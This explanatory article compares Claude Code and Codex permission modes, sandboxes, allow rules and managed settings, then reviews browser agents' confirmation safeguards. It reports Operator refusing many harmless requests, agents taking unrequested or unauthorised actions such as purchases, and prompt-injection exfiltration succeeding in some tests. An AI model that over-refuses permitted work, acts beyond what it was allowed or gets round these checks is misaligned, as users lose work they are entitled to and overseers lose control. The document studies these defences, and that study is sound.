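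OpenAI is also testing permission profiles, another way to define the boundary. OpenAI's *Permissions*, written for Codex versions around 0.138.0, describes a profile as a set of file and network rules under one name. A profile might make the project writable, block reads of `.env` files and permit connections to a few domains. Profiles don't combine with the older sandbox settings. Unless an administrator controls which profiles are available, a `sandbox_mode` line in any configuration file that Codex loads makes it use the older settings, so a forgotten line could cancel a user's rule against reading `.env` files.

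### Claude Code's optional sandbox

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code, initially as a research preview. The post argues that a sandbox has to limit both file and network access. Without a network limit, an agent under an attacker's influence could send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines. Without a file limit, the agent could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

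As of November 2026, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and works on macOS, Linux and WSL2, the Linux environment within Windows. Users can run it with regular permissions, which applies the sandbox's limits but keeps the usual prompts, or with auto-allow, which lets most sandboxed commands run without a prompt, even in Manual mode.

The sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's file-editing tools. In Manual mode with auto-allow, the agent can rewrite a project file through a shell command without asking, but it has to ask before making the same change with an editing tool. Users who turn on auto-allow and expect Manual mode to show every edit will miss some.

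Sandboxed commands can read most of the computer by default, including files that contain credentials, so the network limit is important for preventing commands from sending that data elsewhere. The list of permitted hosts starts empty. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the first time a command tries to reach a new host. Approval lasts for the rest of the session, so if the user approves a package registry for one install, later commands can reach it too.

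When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model may try to run it again outside. If an allow rule already covers the command, it runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. Otherwise, manual mode shows a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". Organisations can turn off these retries. They can also make Claude Code exit if the sandbox fails to start; by default, it continues without one.

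This control takes some upkeep. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because the user has to configure each new capability.

### How the names changed

Codex originally had three approval modes in 2025, according to PromptLayer's glossary entry *Codex approval mode*, which cites OpenAI's help centre. In suggest mode, Codex could read files and propose changes, but it waited for approval before acting. In auto-edit mode, it could write files without asking but needed approval to run shell commands. In full-auto mode, it could do both without asking, inside a sandbox. Suggest and auto-edit resemble Claude Code's Manual and accept-edits modes, so Codex began with a mixture of the two designs.

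Full-auto has always been more restricted than full access in OpenAI's Codex. In OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, a sample settings file called `full_auto` uses `workspace-write` and `on-request`, the same combination as the Auto preset. By then OpenAI had deprecated the `--full-auto` flag for non-interactive runs, and Codex printed a warning when someone used it. Full access has a separate flag, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short.

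In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that Codex users had until then chosen between Default and Full Access. By September, *权限* ("Permissions"), a Chinese-language guide from OpenAI, listed three options: "Ask for approval", one that sends requests to a reviewing model, and "Full access". In the ChatGPT desktop app, the reviewing-model option and "Full access" appear in the menu only after users enable them in the settings.

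"Ask for approval" uses `workspace-write` with `on-request`, so the agent can edit project files and run routine commands without asking. Someone used to Claude Code's Manual mode might expect it to ask before doing either.

Anthropic's mode names can also be confusing. According to Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)*, a vendor's guide, Claude Code's "default" mode was renamed "Manual" in version 2.1.200, on July 3, 2026. Its value in settings files is still `default`, so a user who writes `"defaultMode": "default"` gets Manual mode, even though interactive sessions now normally start in auto mode.

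### The settings compared

The table shows Claude Code's modes as of November 2026 and common Codex combinations as of June 2026. Its entries apply when there are no stored rules and Claude Code's optional sandbox is off.

| Setting | Runs without a prompt | Other actions | Where it is the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Manual | Reads | Asks | Non-interactive runs |
| Claude Code: accept-edits | Reads, project edits, common file commands | Asks | None |
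| Claude Code: plan | Reads, and commands the reviewing model approves | Blocks edits until the user accepts a plan | None |
| Claude Code: auto | Reads, project edits, and actions the reviewing model approves | Usually blocks; asks after repeated blocks | Interactive terminal and VS Code sessions |
| Claude Code: don't-ask | Reads | Refuses | None |
| Claude Code: bypass | Almost everything | Asks about critical deletions and a few other actions | None |
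| Codex: `read-only`, `on-request` | Reads | Asks | Folders without version control |
| Codex: `read-only`, `never` | Reads | Refuses | None |
| Codex: `workspace-write`, `untrusted` | Reads, project edits, trusted commands | Asks | None |
| Codex: `workspace-write`, `on-request` | Reads, project edits, commands inside the sandbox | Asks | Folders under version control |
| Codex: `danger-full-access`, `never` | Shell commands and edits anywhere | May ask about app tools labelled destructive | None |

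When Claude Code runs non-interactively in manual mode, such as from a script, nobody is there to answer approval requests. Claude Code therefore denies any tool call that needs approval, unless the script's author has supplied a rule or another program to approve it.

### Counting the prompts for one task

Suppose an agent fixes a bug in 33 actions: it reads 20 files, makes 5 edits, runs the tests 6 times, installs 1 package and pushes the result once. How often it interrupts the user depends on the setting, and on several assumptions:

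- The files are all inside the project, none is on a protected path, and the agent uses its built-in tools to read and edit them.
- The user has no stored rules and answers each prompt with a plain yes.
- The tests use neither the network nor files outside the project.
- The install contacts one host and writes only where the sandbox permits.
- The push goes to another host over HTTPS, and the user makes the commit beforehand.

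| Actions | Claude Code, Manual | Claude Code, accept-edits | Claude Code, Manual with sandbox auto-allow | Codex, `workspace-write` with `on-request` |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 file reads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 edits | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 test runs | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 package install | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 push | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total prompts | 13 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

The Manual column follows Anthropic's list of tool types, in which reads need no approval but edits and shell commands do. Accept-edits mode removes the five edit prompts, but test runs, installs and pushes still need approval because they aren't on its list of file commands. With the sandbox, the tests run without approval, but edits still need it, as do the install and push, which each connect to a new host. Codex's Auto preset allows everything inside the workspace, so only the install and push need approval, because they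 use the network.

A Claude Code user who turns on both accept-edits mode and the sandbox would see two prompts, the same number as in Codex. Codex with `untrusted` would produce eight prompts, the same number as accept-edits mode alone, if the test command isn't in its trusted set.

Remembered approvals reduce the Manual count from 13 to 4 if the user chooses "don't ask again" at the first test run and allows edits for the rest of the session at the first edit. The edit approval ends with the session, but Claude Code keeps the rule for the test command.

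Several settings produce no prompts, for different reasons. In Claude Code's auto mode, the eight shell commands would go to the reviewing model, and the user would see no prompts if that model approved them all. Bypass mode would run the commands without review. Don't-ask mode would refuse the eight commands and the five edits, so the agent couldn't complete the task.

Some of the assumptions may not hold. Anthropic lists `npm` among the programs that may need to write outside the project, which could add a prompt to retry the command outside the sandbox. A push over SSH fails in Claude Code's sandbox even if the user has allowed the host, because plain `ssh` doesn't use the sandbox's proxy. The agent would then have to ask to run the push outside the sandbox, so the number of prompts would stay the same.

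If the agent made the commit itself, Manual and accept-edits modes would each add a prompt. Codex would probably ask too, because `.git` is read-only in its sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox protects only the hooks and configuration inside `.git`, so with auto-allow the commit would run without a prompt.

### What the 84% figure measured

Anthropic first reported the 84% fall in permission prompts in October 2025. *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), a Japanese translation of the company's October 20 post, attributes the figure to use inside Anthropic. The company repeated the figure in May 2026 without giving the number of sessions, the kinds of task or the settings people used before. The figure measures the change in interruptions, not how many harmful actions the remaining prompts caught.

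In the example task, turning on the sandbox cuts the number of prompts from 13 to 7 (46%) in Manual mode and from 8 to 2 (75%) in accept-edits mode. Switching from Manual to accept-edits mode and turning on the sandbox cuts it from 13 to 2 (85%), which is close to Anthropic's figure, but the change of mode accounts for five of the eleven prompts removed.

The share of prompts that the sandbox alone removes depends on how many local commands the agent runs. With the same install and push, a user in accept-edits mode would need about 11 test runs instead of 6 for the sandbox to remove 84% of the prompts. In Manual mode, where the five edits still prompt, the user would need about 37. Anthropic's 84% reduction is plausible for sessions with many builds and tests, but a user whose agent mostly edits files, or who has already stored rules for the usual commands, would likely see a smaller one.

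## How do command allowlists and remembered approvals work?

A command allowlist is a user's set of allow rules for shell commands. Each rule is a stored pattern that lets matching commands run without a prompt. Users can write a rule themselves or create one by choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt. A rule created at a prompt is a remembered approval. In both cases, the harness compares each new tool call with the pattern.

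### How a rule matches a command

In Claude Code, a rule names a tool and usually adds a pattern in parentheses. `Bash` is the tool that runs shell commands, and an asterisk stands for any text, including spaces. These examples follow the rule reference from Anthropic, which covers versions up to 2.1.292:

| Rule | Matches | Doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| `Bash(npm run build)` | That exact command | `npm run build --watch` |
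| `Bash(npm test *)` | `npm test`, alone or with any options | `npm install` |
| `Bash(ls *)` | `ls -la` | `lsof`, a different program |
| `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` | Pages on example.com | Pages on api.example.com |
| `mcp__github__get_*` | Tools from the `github` server whose names start with `get_` | The server's other tools |

The words before the first asterisk limit which commands a rule allows. `Bash(git log *)` allows only commands that show a project's history, while `Bash(git *)` allows every git command, including `git push`.

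Agents often chain several commands on one line. Claude Code splits the line and runs it without asking only if every part is allowed, so a rule for `npm test` doesn't approve `npm test && git push`. If a command writes its output to a file, Claude Code also checks the file against its separate rules for edits. A general rule doesn't cover some options, so `Bash(find *)` lets the agent search for files, but Claude Code still asks when the `find` command would delete what it finds.

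Codex uses a different format. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, which marks the feature as experimental, Codex treats a command as a list of words and compares the start of that list with the rule's pattern. This rule allows Python's test runner, pytest:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["python", "-m", "pytest"],
    decision = "allow",
)
```

The pattern is always a prefix, so the rule also allows any options that come after `pytest`. A rule's decision can also be `prompt` or `forbidden`. A rule can include a reason, which Codex may show when it asks about a command or refuses it. It can also list examples of commands it should and shouldn't match. Codex checks these examples when it loads the file, so it can catch a badly written pattern before the rule takes effect.

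Codex splits a chain of simple commands the same way Claude Code does. If the script contains more complicated shell features, such as variables or loops, Codex applies the rules to the whole script as one command.

An allow rule grants more in Codex than in Claude Code. Codex runs an allowed command outside the sandbox without a prompt. Claude Code also skips the prompt, but if the user has turned on the optional sandbox, the command normally still starts inside it.

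### Deny, ask and allow

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. Suppose a user has these rules for `gh pr`, the GitHub command for working with pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project):

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Bash(gh pr merge *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(gh pr create *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(gh pr *)"]
  }
}
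```

The agent can run `gh pr view 12` without asking because only the allow rule matches. `gh pr create` matches both the ask and allow rules, so Claude Code prompts the user. Claude Code blocks `gh pr merge 12`, and adding `Bash(gh pr merge 12)` to the allow list wouldn't change that, because a more specific rule doesn't override a list that is checked earlier. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) confirms this order for version 2.1.322.

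A deny rule that names a whole tool, such as `Bash`, removes the tool from the model's context, so the model isn't shown it as an option. A deny rule with a pattern leaves the tool available and blocks only matching calls.

Claude Code also applies allow rules more narrowly than deny rules. The allow rule `Edit(src/**)` covers only the `src` folder directly under the current directory, while the deny rule `Read(secrets/**)` covers a folder called `secrets` at any depth. If a file in an allowed folder is a symbolic link to the user's private SSH key, an allow rule applies only if it matches both the link and the key, but a deny rule applies if it matches either.

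Codex reaches much the same result for commands without using an ordered list. When several rules match a command, it applies the strictest decision, with `forbidden` strictest, followed by `prompt` and then `allow`.

In Codex's permission profiles, a file access rule for a more specific path overrides one for a broader path. OpenAI gives the example of a profile that denies access to `~/Documents` but lets the agent write in `~/Documents/codex`. An allow rule in Claude Code can't make such an exception. The user can add an exception to the deny list, but only for files covered by an earlier entry from the same source. For instance, `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)` blocks all files ending in `.env` except `sample.env`.

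Anthropic warns that a deny rule for a shell command covers the command as the agent usually writes it, but isn't a security boundary around the program. It recommends the sandbox for file and network limits that must hold.

Soldani also notes an exception for mods, add-ons that run inside Claude Code and can approve tool calls. On an individual account with no managed settings, an installed mod can approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block. With managed settings or a Team or Enterprise login, the deny rule holds by default.

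### How long an approval lasts

An approval can last for a single action or indefinitely, depending partly on what the user chooses at the prompt. The table combines Anthropic's documentation with OpenAI's descriptions of Codex.

| How far it reaches | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| One action | "Yes" at a prompt | Approving the action once |
| One session | Approving edits for the session | Approving that type of action for the session |
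| One project | "Don't ask again" for a shell command | Rules in the project's `.codex/rules/` folder |
| One user, all projects | Rules in `~/.claude/settings.json` | Adding a command to the allow list in the terminal |
| A whole organisation | Managed settings | Shared team configuration and enforced requirements |

Claude Code saves a remembered approval of a shell command as a permanent rule, according to Anthropic. It stores the rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, normally at the root of the repository, and applies it to later sessions anywhere in that repository.

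When a user adds a command to the allow list, Codex saves it in `~/.codex/rules/default.rules`, which applies to all of that user's projects. If someone stores a rule for `npm install` while working on one project, the command will also run outside the sandbox in a repository they download next month.

Teams can share Claude Code rules by putting them in `.claude/settings.json` and committing the file with the code, so a downloaded repository may contain its author's allow rules. Claude Code lists these rules in a trust dialog and ignores them until the user agrees to trust the folder. Deny and ask rules in the same file apply immediately because they can only add restrictions. Codex also loads a project's rules only after the user trusts its `.codex` folder.

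### From one answer to a standing rule

When Claude Code asks for permission to run `npm test`, the second option is "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk extends the approval from the command the user has seen to the same command with any options. The rule has no expiry date and isn't limited to the current task, so it will still apply months later, when the user is working on something else and the project's tests have changed.

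Claude Code is designed to keep the saved rule close to what the user saw. If the user chooses "don't ask again" for `git status && npm test`, it saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` already runs without approval. It saves at most five rules from one command line. When the prompt can't show everything a standing rule would allow, Claude Code offers only a one-time approval.

In Codex, the agent may suggest a rule when it asks to run a command outside the sandbox. OpenAI tells users to review the suggested prefix carefully before accepting it. A shorter prefix saves more prompts later because it permits more commands.

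The prompt for `npm test` has an option that adds an allow rule but none that adds a deny rule. Answering "no" blocks the action only that time, and the agent can request it again later. So a user who only responds to prompts can add rules to the allowlist but can't remove them.

### What runs without asking

This effect can be written as an operation on sets. Let S be the actions that the sandbox or approval mode already permits without a prompt, and let A₁ to Aₙ be the actions that each of the user's n allow rules matches. Let B be the actions that the product still blocks or asks about, because of deny rules, ask rules or built-in protections. The set of actions that run unasked, U, is then:

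U = (S ∪ A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ) ∖ B

The symbol ∪ combines sets, and ∖ removes one set from another. Adding another allow rule, Aₙ₊₁, produces a new set:

U′ = U ∪ (Aₙ₊₁ ∖ B)

As long as S and B stay the same, U′ contains everything in U, so a new allow rule can only enlarge the set or leave it unchanged. The set shrinks only when someone removes an allow rule, adds a deny or ask rule, or changes the mode or sandbox.

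A narrow allow rule doesn't limit a broad one. If a user has `Bash(npm *)` and adds `Bash(npm test *)`, the agent can still run every npm command that the first rule allowed. Removing the narrow rule later wouldn't change that. To withdraw permission for a command, the user has to find every rule that matches it. Claude Code's `/permissions` command lists all the rules and the file each one comes from. Any change applies from the agent's next tool call.

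The number of prompts a rule saves is also a poor measure of how much it permits. In the earlier example of a bug fix in 33 actions, Codex's Auto preset prompted twice, once for a package install and once for a push. A stored rule for `npm install` would remove one of those prompts, but it would add to U every package the agent might install with that command.

When Claude Code's sandbox and its auto-allow setting are on, an ask rule for the whole `Bash` tool doesn't trigger a prompt for most sandboxed commands outside plan mode, because the sandbox replaces the prompt. A more specific ask rule, such as `Bash(git push *)`, still triggers one.

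### One test command or any Python program

Suppose a user is tired of approving Python tests and wants a rule to stop the prompts. Three possible rules all allow `python -m pytest`, which runs the project's tests, but they differ in what else they allow:

| Command | `Bash(python -m pytest)` | `Bash(python -m pytest *)` | `Bash(python *)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `python -m pytest` | Runs | Runs | Runs |
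| `python -m pytest tests/test_auth.py` | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| `python report.py` | Asks | Asks | Runs |
| `python cleanup.py`, a script the agent has just written | Asks | Asks | Runs |

The first rule matches only one exact command, so the user still has to give approval when the agent tries to test a single file. The second covers pytest with any options, which is probably what the user intended.

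The third rule permits any Python program, although it looks only slightly broader. The Python interpreter runs whatever instructions a script contains, including ones that delete files, read credentials or send data over the network. Since the agent can write scripts, the rule lets it do almost anything that the user's own account can do. In Codex, a rule with the pattern `["python"]` would be equally broad, and the commands would run outside the sandbox.

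A pattern-matching rule can authorise more than the user expected, because it restricts the wording of a command but not its effects. For example, `Bash(python *)` puts almost no limit on what an approved command can do. Anthropic says such rules are common among Claude Code users.

### Why auto mode sets broad rules aside

Claude Code's auto mode suspends rules such as `Bash(python *)` because they would let commands skip the reviewing model. Anthropic explains that many users had created these rules for convenience when they were approving actions manually. Anthropic lists the suspended rules in a guide that covers version 2.1.302:

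- rules that allow every shell command, such as `Bash(*)`;
- rules with a wildcard after an interpreter, such as `Bash(python*)`;
- rules for package managers' `run` commands, which start scripts that a project defines;
- rules that let the agent start other agents;
- rules for Monitor, a tool that runs its commands through the shell.

In auto mode, Claude Code suspends some rules but keeps narrow ones such as `Bash(npm test)`. It restores the suspended rules when the session leaves auto mode, and it doesn't change the user's settings files.

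Switching from auto mode to Manual can therefore reduce oversight of some commands. A user with the allow rule `Bash(python *)` might switch to Manual to watch the agent more closely. The reviewing model checked each Python command in auto mode, but the rule applies again in Manual, so those commands run without a review or a prompt.

Anthropic acknowledges that any list of dangerous rules will be incomplete. A narrow rule can also allow a harmful option that its author didn't anticipate. Users who want more coverage can turn on `classifyAllShell`, which suspends all allow rules for shell commands in auto mode, so commands that used to run immediately must wait for the reviewing model. After a user runs `/auto-mode-setup`, which drafts auto mode settings, Claude Code also offers to delete allow rules that auto mode ignores or that approve destructive commands.

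### What administrators can fix for everyone

In Claude Code, administrators can limit what employees' stored approvals allow by deploying managed settings, which take priority over users' settings files and command-line options. If a managed rule denies an action, no allow rule at any other level can permit it. Administrators can also choose the starting mode, turn off bypass mode or auto mode, and make managed settings the only settings source for permission rules, so that allow rules in employees' own settings files no longer apply.

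Auto mode has an additional set of rules, written as ordinary sentences for the reviewing model. Anthropic divides them by what can override them:

- `hard_deny` rules block an action whatever the user says in the conversation.
- `soft_deny` rules block an action unless an exception applies or the user has specifically asked for it.
- `allow` rules are the exceptions to `soft_deny` rules.

The built-in hard deny blocks data exfiltration, meaning sending code or secrets to an outside party. An organisation could add its own hard deny, such as one that blocks changes to its payroll database. The reviewing model should then block such a change even if an employee tells the agent to make it.

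An employee can override an organisation's soft denies by adding an `allow` entry to their own settings. Such an entry doesn't override hard denies, but these apply only in auto mode and depend on the reviewing model recognising the action. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends managed deny rules instead, although these can only match patterns.

A custom list replaces Anthropic's built-in one unless it contains the text `$defaults`. Someone who adds a single hard-deny rule without that text loses the built-in rule against data exfiltration.

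For Codex, OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, written after the April 2026 release of Auto-review, distinguishes between managed defaults and requirements. Managed defaults are starting values. Users can change them during a session, and Codex applies them again the next time it starts. Users can't override requirements. If someone chooses a setting that a requirement forbids, Codex switches to a permitted value and tells them. Administrators can use requirements to control:

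- which approval policies and sandbox modes users may choose;
- which network destinations commands may reach, provided that the sandbox allows network access at all;
- which files the agent may not read;
- which MCP servers users may turn on;
- whether a person or the reviewing model answers approval requests.

Requirements can also include command rules, but only with the decision `prompt` or `forbidden`. Codex applies the strictest matching rule, so these rules can only reduce the set of commands that run without approval. In one of OpenAI's examples, Codex must ask before starting `bash`, `sh` or `zsh`, which run shell scripts.

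Codex applies requirements from OpenAI's cloud service on a "best-effort basis". It keeps a local copy and fetches a new one when that copy expires. If it has no valid copy and the fetch fails, it continues without the cloud requirements. Administrators can also install requirements on each computer, and those don't depend on the fetch.

### OpenAI's own configuration

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026) includes parts of the company's internal Codex configuration. Its requirements permit only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` sandbox modes, so employees can't select full access. Web searches must use OpenAI's stored index instead of live pages.

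In the published sample, the network policy lets Codex connect to OpenAI's own domains and a Microsoft login service without asking. It blocks pastebin.com, a site for sharing text publicly, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

OpenAI also published two of its allow rules, which let specific subcommands for inspecting things run outside the sandbox. One covers `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which display pull requests. The other covers the `get`, `describe` and `logs` subcommands of `kubectl`, a tool for managing clusters of servers. A rule for everything beginning with `kubectl` would also have let the agent delete running services.

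The configuration is looser about local files. It makes all of `~/development` writable, so an agent working on one project can change any other project in that folder without asking. OpenAI sends requests that cross the sandbox boundary to Auto-review, its reviewing model. Both settings are in the ordinary configuration file, while the limits on sandbox modes, web search and network destinations are in the requirements file.

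OpenAI distributes its managed settings through the cloud service, Apple's system for managing company Macs, and files on individual computers. It says this lets it keep a consistent baseline while testing different configurations by team, user group or environment.

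## What must browser and computer-use agents hand back to the user?

A stored rule can match `git push` because the command's text names the operation. A click has no such text, so a browser agent has to work out from the screen whether its next click will spend money and, if so, stop and involve the user.

Since January 2025, OpenAI has trained its agents to ask the user before taking some actions. Its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, describe its training methods and how often the models failed to ask.

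### Finding the consequential step

A button's label only partly indicates what the button does. "Continue" may open a list of delivery options in one shop and charge a saved card in another. The effect of a click also depends on the rest of the page, such as the name in an email's recipient field or the number of messages the agent has selected. An agent that works from screenshots has to read all of this from an image.

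In tests of Operator, its first browser agent, OpenAI found that the model struggled with long, random-looking strings such as DNA sequences, access keys and Bitcoin wallet addresses. It almost always read them off the screen and retyped them instead of copying and pasting, and it made mistakes. Asking the user for approval would be a weak remedy, because the user would have to compare the string character by character to notice an error.

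For many other mistakes, asking is easier for the model than acting correctly. A model may pick the wrong recipient for an email, but it only has to notice that it is about to send one in order to ask first, and the user can then correct the recipient. A confirmation can therefore catch the model's own mistake, as long as the model recognises what kind of step it is taking.

### Operator's four devices

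OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by source: harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model, and websites designed to manipulate the agent. It gave Operator four ways to return control to the user or decline to act.

Operator asks for confirmation just before finalising an action that changes something outside the conversation. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user tells Operator to email a request for a password reset. Operator drafts the email and asks before sending it. In another, the user wants to delete all the emails under one Gmail label, and Operator selects them and asks before deleting them.

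Because the agent asks for approval at the final step, it doesn't need to ask about earlier steps such as searching for a product or filling a cart. The user isn't charged until checkout, when they can check the item, price and address together. This works less well when an earlier step has an effect of its own. For example, some websites send a form's contents to their servers as the visitor types, so asking at the "Submit" button would be too late to keep the information private.

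For passwords and payment details, Operator uses a takeover, in which the user controls the browser and does the typing. The user doesn't have to tell the agent the password. But once the user has logged in and handed the browser back, the agent can do whatever the website lets that user do.

Watch mode partly addresses this problem by pausing Operator on certain sites, including email services, if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. Operator then shows a notice that the site handles sensitive data, and the user can keep the task paused or return to monitoring it. Watch mode is triggered by the site, so it doesn't depend on the model recognising a particular click as risky. But Operator can detect only whether the user is present and active, not whether they are paying attention.

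Operator refuses some tasks, including banking transactions and high-stakes decisions. On a set of synthetic examples, it refused 94% of the tasks it should have. OpenAI tuned the first release to be especially cautious, which made it less useful. On a standard ChatGPT test that includes harmless requests, Operator avoided needless refusals in 55% of cases, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model OpenAI built it on.

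### The first tests

Operator made 13 errors on 100 prompts without its safeguards, and five were hard to reverse or possibly severe. In those five cases, it sent an email to the wrong recipient, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, removed labels from emails in bulk (twice), and ordered the wrong item for a food delivery. With only 100 prompts, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

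The 92% figure for confirmations comes from a separate set of 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action. It measures confirmation recall, the share of cases requiring confirmation in which the model asked for it. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If that reduction applied evenly to the five serious errors, their rate would fall to about one in 200 tasks.

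This estimate is probably optimistic. A 90% reduction is so close to 92% recall that it seems to assume users catch almost every error they are asked to confirm. A user who asked Operator to tidy an inbox might well approve a bulk change without checking which emails it covered. Mistakes and missed confirmations may also occur together, since a model that misreads a page badly enough to press the wrong button may not realise that the button needs a confirmation. In one public case, Operator bought eggs that its user hadn't asked it to buy.

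In July 2025, OpenAI combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a terminal and connections to services such as Google Drive to create ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent kept Operator's confirmations and watch mode. If it entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task.

ChatGPT agent's overall confirmation recall was 91.0%. OpenAI called this an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were "false negatives", which presumably means the model asked for confirmation but the test didn't count it. OpenAI didn't publish a corrected figure. The same table lists 90.8% for the original Operator and 92.1% for a later version based on o3, a reasoning model. OpenAI doesn't explain why the 90.8% differs from the 92% it reported in January, but the gap is small enough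 to come from a rerun or a slightly different set of tasks.

For the most serious actions, recall was much higher:

- 100.0% for financial transactions;
- 100.0% for changes to permissions, such as who can open a document in cloud storage;
- 99.9% for high-stakes communications.

OpenAI also worried that the agent might type personal information into an online form when the user didn't expect it. It tested the agent by hand on eight tasks with a high risk of such a leak, and the agent passed all eight. That is encouraging, but eight tasks are too few to reliably reveal a failure that might occur once in 50.

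The refusal rate, however, fell for high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts. ChatGPT agent refused 89% of them, compared with 92% for the original Operator and 98% for the o3 version. If the agent didn't refuse a transfer, the user would have had to rely on the confirmation before the final click.

Confirmations are also a defence against prompt injection. If a web page tricks the agent into trying to send someone a private file, the agent may still ask before sending it, and the user can refuse. In browser tests based on attacks that red-teamers had found, ChatGPT agent's model ignored irrelevant instructions 95% of the time. When an attack required it to fetch private information and send it out, it resisted only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the o3 version of Operator. These results cover the model alone, without the monitors and filters around it.

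A confirmation is an uncertain defence when an attacker is trying to mislead the model that has to ask for it, so OpenAI added limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. At launch, the terminal could make only simple download requests, for images and certain datasets, and OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory to stop attackers from extracting its contents through the agent.

### Confirmation recall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6

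OpenAI later built computer use into its general models and continued to test whether they asked for confirmation. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports scores of 0.94 for general confirmations, 1.00 for financial transactions and 0.98 for high-stakes communications. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) repeats those scores and adds three new models: Sol, the flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI describes the scores only as results for "user confirmations", but the categories closely match those of the earlier recall tests.

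| Model | General confirmations | Financial transactions | High-stakes communications |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

General recall has barely changed since ChatGPT agent's 91.0%, although the models have become far more capable in other ways. One possible reason is that the remaining cases are matters of opinion. If reasonable people disagree about whether archiving a conversation needs confirmation, no model will match the answer key every time. The miscounted successes in the ChatGPT agent test support this explanation, but OpenAI hasn't published the missed cases, so they could equally be real failures.

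OpenAI rounds scores to two decimal places, so a model that failed to ask about one payment in 250 would still score 1.00.

These recall scores also don't measure how often a model asked when no confirmation was required. A reader would need that figure to judge whether the model asks at the right times, because a model that asked before every click would have perfect recall and be almost unusable.

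### Ten consequential steps

A recall of 94% applies to one step, but a long task may contain many steps that need confirmation. Suppose an agent organises a small conference and has to make ten bookings, payments or announcements. If each step has a 94% chance of triggering a confirmation, and the steps are independent, the chance that the agent asks about all ten is:

0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54

In tasks that need ten confirmations, the agent would ask all ten times in about 54% of cases and take at least one consequential step without asking in the other 46%. At GPT-5.3 Codex's score of 91%, the chance of asking all ten times falls to 39%. At 98%, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra for financial transactions, it rises to 82%.

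Independence means that missing one confirmation doesn't change the agent's chance of missing the next. This may well be false, because an agent that doesn't recognise a particular website's payment button may fail to recognise it every time. At the extreme, the agent misses all ten confirmations in 6% of tasks and none in the other 94%.

Misses could also be spread more evenly across tasks than chance would make them. A user who notices an unapproved booking may tell the agent to ask next time, which makes a second miss less likely. If no task had more than one miss, the ten 6% risks would add up to 60%, and only 40% of tasks would have every confirmation.

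At 94% recall, the chance that an agent misses no confirmations in a task with ten steps that need them is between 40% and 94%. The average is 0.6 missed confirmations per task anywhere in that range. When misses cluster, fewer users experience one, but those who do experience several, such as during a series of purchases on the same site.

Most missed confirmations do no harm, because the agent was about to do what the user wanted anyway. The calculation gives the chance of a missed confirmation, which is higher than the chance of an error getting through.

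### Platform policies and developer policies

OpenAI set Operator's confirmation rules. By GPT-5.5, developers who built products on OpenAI's model could supply some of the rules. OpenAI trained the model to follow both a platform policy for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that developers can configure and place in the developer message, a set of instructions that the product's users don't write.

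The two combine through OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, in which OpenAI's own instructions outrank the developer's, and the developer's outrank the user's. A developer building an agent for a hospital could require confirmation before every form submission, including ones that OpenAI's policy would let through. A developer testing an online shop with dummy accounts could tell the agent not to ask about routine clicks. If that developer also waived a confirmation that OpenAI's policy required, the model should still ask.

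OpenAI gives two reasons for this design. It can update the system-level policy quickly when it finds a problem, and developers can adjust how often the model asks in their own products. Writing the policy as text also allows rule changes without retraining the model.

Both policies are instructions to the model, so a rule to confirm before any payment has no effect if the model doesn't recognise a payment page. The permission levels for ChatGPT's connected apps, by contrast, apply to defined actions.

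### Outcomes with and without a confirmation policy

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a test of how often an agent did something it shouldn't have. OpenAI put its models in realistic workplace applications for messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely.

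OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy in the model's instructions. The policy, which users get by default, tells the model when to pause for approval, such as before making purchases or sending certain communications. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
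|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
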